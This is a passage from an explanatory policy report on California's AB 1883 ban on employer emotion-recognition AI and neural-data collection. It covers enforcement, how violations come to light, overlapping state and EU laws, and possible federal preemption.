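Senate Appropriations Committee staff estimated that enforcement would cost the Commissioner's division $2.6 million in the 2026–27 fiscal year and $2.5 million in each later year. The 2026–27 fiscal year ends on 30 June 2027, only six months after employers have to comply, so much of that year's cost may be for preparation.

The money would come from the Labor Enforcement and Compliance Fund, but AB 1883 doesn't appropriate any. Legislators had already passed the 2026–27 budget when they approved the bill in August. Unless they have added money since, the division will at first have to enforce the law with its existing staff. Committee staff made their estimate before the bill changed from "shall enforce" to "may enforce", so the division could lawfully spend much less than they estimated.

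The California State Auditor reported in May 2024 that the Labor Commissioner's office had a backlog of about 47,000 wage claims in mid-2023 and often took two years or longer to process a claim. The backlog may have changed since then, and AB 1883 cases don't go through the same hearings. But an office that is short of staff could reasonably put claims for months of unpaid wages ahead of complaints about emotion-reading software.

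The bill also regulates conduct that Assembly Appropriations Committee staff described as "generally outside the usual scope of enforcement" for the Commissioner. In a wage case, an investigator can compare time records with paychecks, but proving that a call center is reading emotions may require the vendor's contract, the software's settings and the reports that supervisors receive. If the vendor says its product measures only how fast people speak, someone has to test that claim.

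Small cases may not be worth taking to court. Senate staff estimate that running a courtroom for a day costs about $10,500, which is 21 times the maximum penalty for one violation. Issuing a citation costs less. An enforcer also has a much stronger reason to bring a case against a large employer if it counts a separate violation for each employee affected.

### How a violation would come to light

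AB 1883 doesn't require employers to tell employees or the state which tools they use. Enforcement will therefore depend heavily on complaints, and some tools are much easier to notice than others.

| Tool | What the employee is likely to notice |
|---|---|
| EEG headband | The device itself, though perhaps not everything it records |
| Tone coach | Prompts on the screen during calls |
| Mood scores from recorded calls, seen only by managers | Probably nothing |
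| Sentiment analysis of chat messages | Probably nothing |

Assembly Appropriations Committee staff noted that many workers know their employer monitors them but not how far the monitoring goes. A call-center agent who hears that "this call may be recorded" cannot tell whether software then scores the recording for frustration. Supervisors who read a hidden tool's reports and technicians who set it up are the most likely to know about it. Unlike SB 294, AB 1883 has no protection of its own against retaliation, but California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected violations.

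The CCPA also gives employees of larger for-profit companies the right to see the personal information their employer holds about them. According to the Senate labor committee analysis on the CalMatters page, that includes inferences about a worker's characteristics. An employee could therefore request their file and find mood scores. But the request would reveal them only if the employer answered fully, and few people are likely to ask unless they already suspect something.

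Unions may also discover violations, since they can generally demand information they need for bargaining. A union that asks every employer for a list of its monitoring software could find tools that no employee had noticed. Other violations may be discovered by accident, when a dismissed employee sues for discrimination and their lawyer obtains the employer's records, or when a vendor names a customer in its advertising.

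AB 1883 uses an existing procedure for retaliation complaints, which gives workers one year to file. If that deadline also applies to complaints under AB 1883, an employee who learns about a hidden tool 14 months after the employer stopped using it may be too late to file.

The chance of detection matters as much as the size of the penalty. With a 5% chance of getting caught, the call center in the earlier example would face an expected penalty of at most $25 if the whole program counted as one violation, $5,000 if each employee counted as one, and $100,000 if each employee's shift did. Many employers will comply anyway, on their lawyers' advice or to avoid publicity. But an employer willing to take the risk could gain more from a hidden tool than it expects to pay in penalties.

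## Other laws on the same tools and the question of federal override

An employer that reads its employees' emotions could get into legal trouble in California even without AB 1883. Several older laws restrict parts of the practice, but none bans it outright, and some don't apply to public agencies or small companies.

### Older California laws

California's constitution lists privacy among people's inalienable rights. The California Supreme Court held in *Hill v. NCAA* (1994) that people can enforce that right against private organizations as well as the government. They have to show a serious invasion of privacy they could reasonably expect, and the organization can then defend itself by giving a legitimate reason for the invasion.

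Employees can lose privacy suits even when the surveillance seems alarming. In *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009), the director of a home for abused children hid a camera in an office that two employees shared, hoping to find out who was viewing pornography on a computer there at night. The court accepted that this intruded on the employees' privacy but ruled for the employer, mainly because the director had a good reason and kept the surveillance limited. A court would weigh the same interests if an agent sued over a tone coach, and an employer that had told its agents about the software would have a fairly strong defense. Under AB 1883, a court does not weigh these interests, because legislators have already decided to put employees' privacy first.

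The rule on recordings is stricter but narrower. Section 632 of the Penal Code bars anyone from recording a confidential conversation without the consent of everyone in it, according to the April analysis of the bill by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Call centers usually get that consent by announcing that they may record the call. The section doesn't limit what software may then infer from the recording, so it doesn't protect agents from having their moods scored.

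In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal judge let callers pursue a claim under a related wiretapping rule. They alleged that Google had listened in through the AI it supplied to other companies' call centers. But that claim also depends on a lack of consent, not on what the software inferred.

Two laws on lie detection come closer to emotion recognition. Section 637.3 of the Penal Code forbids using a system that examines stress patterns in a person's voice to decide whether they are telling the truth, unless the person agrees in writing beforehand. The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 generally stops private employers from using lie detectors on employees and applicants, and its definition of a lie detector includes voice stress analyzers. Both laws apply only when the purpose is to detect lies, so a bank would probably break them by analyzing a teller's voice for signs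 of lying about missing cash, but not by analyzing it for boredom.

FEHA, the state's employment discrimination law, applies to public and private employers with at least five employees. Under state regulations that took effect in October 2025, software that analyzes an applicant's tone of voice or facial expressions may discriminate by race, national origin, gender or disability. An agent with a stammer could therefore sue if the software kept flagging their speech and the flags cost them a bonus, but FEHA doesn't cover workers whom the software misreads for reasons unrelated to a protected characteristic. Unlike AB 1883, FEHA protects job applicants and lets people sue in their own names.

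### What the CCPA gives employees of larger companies

The CCPA applies only to for-profit businesses that meet at least one of three tests: they have annual revenue above about $26.6 million; they buy, sell or share the personal information of at least 100,000 people or households; or they earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. (A news article about the law's 2024 amendment, *California Extends Data Privacy Protections to Brain Waves with SB 1223*, wrongly joins the tests with "and".) Until the end of 2022, the CCPA exempted most data about employees.

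That amendment, SB 1223, added neural data to the CCPA's list of sensitive personal information, which also includes genetic data and precise location. AB 1883 copies SB 1223's definition of neural data almost word for word, replacing "consumer's" with "employee's". Arguments about SB 1223 may therefore help settle what AB 1883 covers, including whether a muscle-sensing wristband collects neural data. Jared Genser, general counsel of the NeuroRights Foundation, which sponsored SB 1223, expected it to apply to Meta's Orion glasses because they work with a "neurotechnology wristband". That wristband reads electrical signals from the muscles, so his view supports treating such devices as collecting neural data. But Genser speaks for one supporter, not the legislature, and he also said that only medical-grade devices could capture neural data as the law defines it.

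Nita Farahany, a professor at Duke University who studies the ethics of neurotechnology, thought the definition too narrow because it leaves out heart rate and eye tracking. AB 1883's provisions on brain activity have the same gap, but its ban on reading emotions partly fills it, since the ban covers AI that infers a feeling from any signal.

Employees of a business covered by the CCPA can find out what data it holds on them, correct mistakes, ask it to delete data and limit how it uses sensitive information, though it may still use that information for certain necessary purposes. The CCPA also requires a business to collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose. A regulator might use that rule against a company that recorded brain activity merely to measure concentration, but would have to prove a violation in each case.

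New CCPA rules on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027, the same day as AB 1883. They cover software that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in decisions such as hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal. The business must tell people beforehand, explain a decision on request and, in many cases, let them opt out or appeal to a person. These rules wouldn't apply to a tone coach that only prompts agents, because it makes no such decision. Separate rules require a business to assess the risks when it systematically observes employees and uses software to infer their performance, reliability or behavior, but the business could keep using the tool after completing the assessment.

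AB 1883 adds the most protection for workers the CCPA leaves out. A county's emergency dispatchers have no CCPA rights, and neither do the agents at a typical 30-person answering service. AB 1883 gives both groups the same protection as a large insurer's agents. Oakland Privacy told legislators that the CCPA provided only "basement protections" and that extra rules for workers were therefore "neither duplicative nor excessive".

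The CCPA is still the better law for some people. It covers contractors and job applicants at larger businesses, and its basic fine of $2,663 per violation is more than five times AB 1883's maximum.

### The European Union's ban

The EU's AI Act took effect in August 2024, as HR Dive noted. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) has forbidden companies to sell, put into service or use AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

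The European ban covers fewer signals than California's. The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that works from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or the way someone types. The European Commission applied that definition to the workplace ban in guidelines published in February 2025, so the ban does not cover software that judges mood only from the words of a message. AB 1883 is not limited to biometric data. The Associated Press report carried by ABC News described AB 1883 as a ban on using biometric data to predict emotions, but that description fits the EU's law better.

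The guidelines also follow the Act's preamble in treating fatigue and pain as physical states, not emotions. So a French trucking company could give its drivers EEG caps that measure only fatigue without breaking this ban, though it would still have to follow European data protection law.

For tools that do read emotions, the guidelines interpret the exceptions narrowly. Safety means protecting life and health, so an employer can't use that exception to catch thieves. The medical exception doesn't cover general monitoring of stress or burnout. A call center can't track its agents' anger by webcam or voice, although it can track its customers' anger.

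The Commission's guidelines allow one use that AB 1883 forbids. An employer may use emotion recognition to train someone if personnel managers never see the results and the results can't affect the person's job. California's business coalition wanted similar limits on what employers do with the readings. The guidelines don't bind courts, though, so the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the ban differently.

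| | EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(f) | AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 2 February 2025 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who must comply | Sellers and users of the software | Employers |
| Signals covered | Biometric data only | Any, including text |
| Fatigue | Not an emotion | Not addressed |
| Medical uses | Exempt | No exemption |
| Safety uses | Exempt, narrowly | Disputed |
| Collecting neural data | No separate ban | Banned |
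| Maximum penalty | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $500 per violation |

For smaller companies, the EU's limit is the lower of the two amounts. The EU's maximum is still far higher than the penalty under AB 1883, even if a court counts each employee as a separate violation.

High maximum fines deter employers only if a regulator is ready to impose them. EU countries had until August 2025 to name the authorities that enforce the AI Act, and many missed the deadline. The best-known European penalty for this kind of software came earlier, in 2022, when Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints (about €650,000 at the time) under general data protection law. The bank had used AI to analyze the emotions in recorded customer service calls, partly to check the quality of its agents' work. The case suggests that a general privacy law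 enforced by a well-funded regulator can matter more than a specific ban that has no such regulator.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus, which EU legislators took up in 2026. The proposal left the workplace ban unchanged. It would mainly postpone the rules for high-risk systems, which include emotion recognition tools the ban doesn't cover. A European employer that relies on the safety exception would therefore have more time to meet requirements such as human oversight.

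### Other American states

AB 1883 appears to be the first state law in the United States that flatly bans employers from reading employees' emotions. Existing laws elsewhere mostly require notice or consent, or regulate decisions rather than monitoring.

| State | Main rule | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| New York, Connecticut and Delaware | Employers must give notice of electronic monitoring | Employers may still monitor |
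| Illinois | Written consent to collect face or voice prints; consent before AI analyzes a video interview | Employers may proceed with consent |
| Maryland | Consent to use facial recognition in a job interview | Applicants only |
| Colorado | Disclosure and other rights for automated decisions from 1 January 2027 | Regulates decisions, not monitoring as such |

Consent laws protect workers less when refusing could put their jobs at risk, which was one of the supporters' main arguments for a ban. An Illinois call center, for example, could make agreeing to a voice scan a condition of the job. But Illinois lets employees sue over violations of its biometric law and recover at least $1,000, so an employer that fails to complete the required paperwork may owe much more there than under AB 1883.

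Colorado passed the first law on neural data in 2024, a few months before California, and Montana and Connecticut followed. The Colorado, Montana and Connecticut laws do little for employees. Colorado and Connecticut protect neural data through consumer privacy laws that exclude people acting as employees, so an employer in Denver can collect EEG readings from its staff without violating the state's neural-data law. Montana added its protection to a law aimed mainly at companies that sell genetic and brain-data products to consumers.

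Colorado has replaced a broad 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination with SB 26-189, which passed the state House by 57 votes to 6 on 9 May 2026, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*. The new law on automated decisions relies on disclosure and consumer rights.

Legislators in Massachusetts and Vermont proposed rules closer to California's in 2025. Much like Bryan's unsuccessful AB 1221, their bills would have restricted electronic monitoring in general and kept employers from combining it with emotion recognition. Jones (2026), writing for a technology trade association in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, described bipartisan interest in regulating AI across the states.

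### The White House's campaign against state AI laws

In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It instructs federal agencies to put pressure on states in five ways:

1. The Justice Department sets up a task force whose only job is to sue over state AI laws.
2. The Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state laws.
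3. Commerce withholds some broadband money from states on the list, and other agencies consider similar conditions for their grants.
4. The Federal Communications Commission considers a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains when federal consumer law overrides state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs".
5. White House advisers draft legislation that would override conflicting state laws.

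An executive order can't repeal a state law. The law firm Taft notes in *Executive Order 14365* that the order "does not overturn any existing or proposed state AI law". State laws already in force stay fully enforceable unless a court intervenes, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*. AB 1883 will therefore apply from 1 January unless a judge blocks it or Congress overrides it first.

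AB 1883 is also a poor fit for the order, because the order's main examples are laws that make AI models change their answers or force companies to disclose information, and AB 1883 does neither. Commerce's list was due in March 2026, six months before Newsom signed the bill, but Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) noted in May that Commerce had not yet published it.

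The conditions on grants could matter more. The order suggests that agencies ask states to promise not to enforce conflicting AI laws while they receive the money. Because AB 1883 leaves enforcement optional, the Labor Commissioner could probably make that promise without breaking the law. However, the state's promise might not stop a city attorney from suing an employer.

In July 2026, the FTC (2026) proposed the policy statement that the order had requested. The agency argues that Colorado's law pushes companies to distort their models' answers, and that federal law "impliedly" overrides such a law wherever the two conflict. In a comment opposing the proposal, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group, replied that the agency can't override state AI laws that Congress has left in place. Even if the FTC is right, its argument doesn't fit AB 1883 well. A call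 center that turns off mood scoring isn't deceiving anyone with a false answer, because the software no longer produces a score.

### Could a court strike AB 1883 down?

The best-known lawsuits against state AI laws challenge other laws. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and in April 2026 the Justice Department moved to join the case. The department's complaint was based on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. xAI also argued that the law was too vague and burdened commerce between states, according to Jenner & Block. In July, xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on software that makes fake nude images, according to ABC News' *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026). The Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI in that case too, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides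 with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

xAI's experience in California has been less encouraging for challengers. It sued over AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, but a district court refused to suspend the law while the case continued. xAI took that ruling to a federal appeals court.

The Colorado arguments would be weaker against AB 1883. The equal protection claim concerns how companies treat different groups, and AB 1883 treats every employee alike. States have long regulated how employers treat their staff, so the law would probably survive a claim about interstate commerce as long as enforcers apply it only to people working in California. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld a California rule on pork that affected farms in other states far more directly.

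Vagueness is the more plausible complaint, because the law doesn't define "emotional state" and its safety clause has two possible meanings. Courts usually tolerate some uncertainty in laws that regulate businesses and carry only civil penalties. A mining company unsure about its fatigue-monitoring caps would have a better chance of persuading a court to interpret the safety clause in its favor than to strike down the whole law.

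The July amendments also removed a serious legal weakness. Federal law on unions generally prevents states from regulating conduct that it already protects or prohibits. The spring versions of the bill barred employers from inferring who was organizing a union, and business groups could have argued that this was a matter for the National Labor Relations Board. The ban on reading emotions has much less to do with the board's work.

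### What Congress might do

Congress could override AB 1883 much more easily than a court could, but its attempts to override state AI laws have so far failed. In 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a five-year pause on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws*. Republican leaders then tried to add a similar measure to the annual defense bill but gave up.

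The White House tried again in March 2026 with a framework for national legislation. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported that the framework asked Congress to override state laws on AI developers' liability, but that a lack of consensus threatened the plan from the start.

Two later drafts show how much depends on the wording.

| Draft | Effect on state laws | Likely effect on AB 1883 |
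|---|---|---|
| House, June 2026 | Overrides some state AI laws for three years, but not laws on using or deploying AI | None |
| Senate, September 2026 | Would override state AI laws | Depends on the final scope |

Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts wrote the House draft. Its override of state laws would last three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and would not affect laws "related to the use or deployment of AI models", ArcaMax reported. That exception should protect AB 1883, which regulates how employers use software. Trahan's office named AB 2013, which governs what developers must publish about their models, as one of the laws the draft would override. The draft also has its own rules for employers, including on layoffs and on workers who raise concerns about AI, according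 to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*.

The Senate draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If its override covered every state law that mentions AI, AB 1883 could become unenforceable, even though the draft's rules have little to do with call centers or fatigue caps.

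The executive order's plan for legislation would also leave AB 1883 open to override. The plan lists kinds of state law that Congress should leave alone, including child safety rules and rules on a state government's own use of AI, but not employment laws. An override that followed this plan could therefore end the ban for private employers but keep it for state agencies, even though the public-employer coalition had argued that its members needed the rule less.

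The November elections have made a sweeping override less likely. Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January. *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026) expected more oversight of technology companies, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advised companies to use the weeks before the new Congress to prepare for inquiries. But Trahan's role in the House draft shows that some Democrats will accept a limited override, and they could more easily support a law that left state employment rules in place.

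### One national rule or many state ones

The executive order in the Federal Register argues that 50 sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and could slow the United States in its race with foreign rivals. It also objects that some state laws effectively regulate companies beyond the state's borders. AB 1883 does create a nuisance for a national company, which might run one call-center system in California, another with consent forms in Illinois and a third everywhere else. California cities could also add stricter rules.

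This argument is stronger for developers than for employers. A company that trains a large model can't easily train it differently for each state. Employers already follow different state rules on wages, breaks and sick leave. Switching off a mood-detection feature for staff in one state also takes much less work than building a new model.

Supporters of state action reply that the choice is often between a state rule and no rule. When Newsom signed AB 1883, he said California had to do more "in the absence of federal leadership", according to ABC News. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), written for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues against overriding state laws. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the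 executive order issued six months earlier.

State laws also limit the harm a mistake can do. If California's ban keeps useful fatigue sensors away from miners, other states can see the results and write a clearer safety exception. A national ban with the same flaw would affect every mine in the country and leave no state without the ban for comparison. But employees in other states have to wait for that evidence before they get similar protection, and many of them work for companies that also employ Californians.

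When Congress restricted lie detectors at work in 1988, it set a national minimum standard for private employers and let states and union contracts set stricter rules. A national law on emotion recognition could do the same. It would protect a call-center agent in Texas and leave AB 1883 in force in California, but employers would still face different rules in different states.
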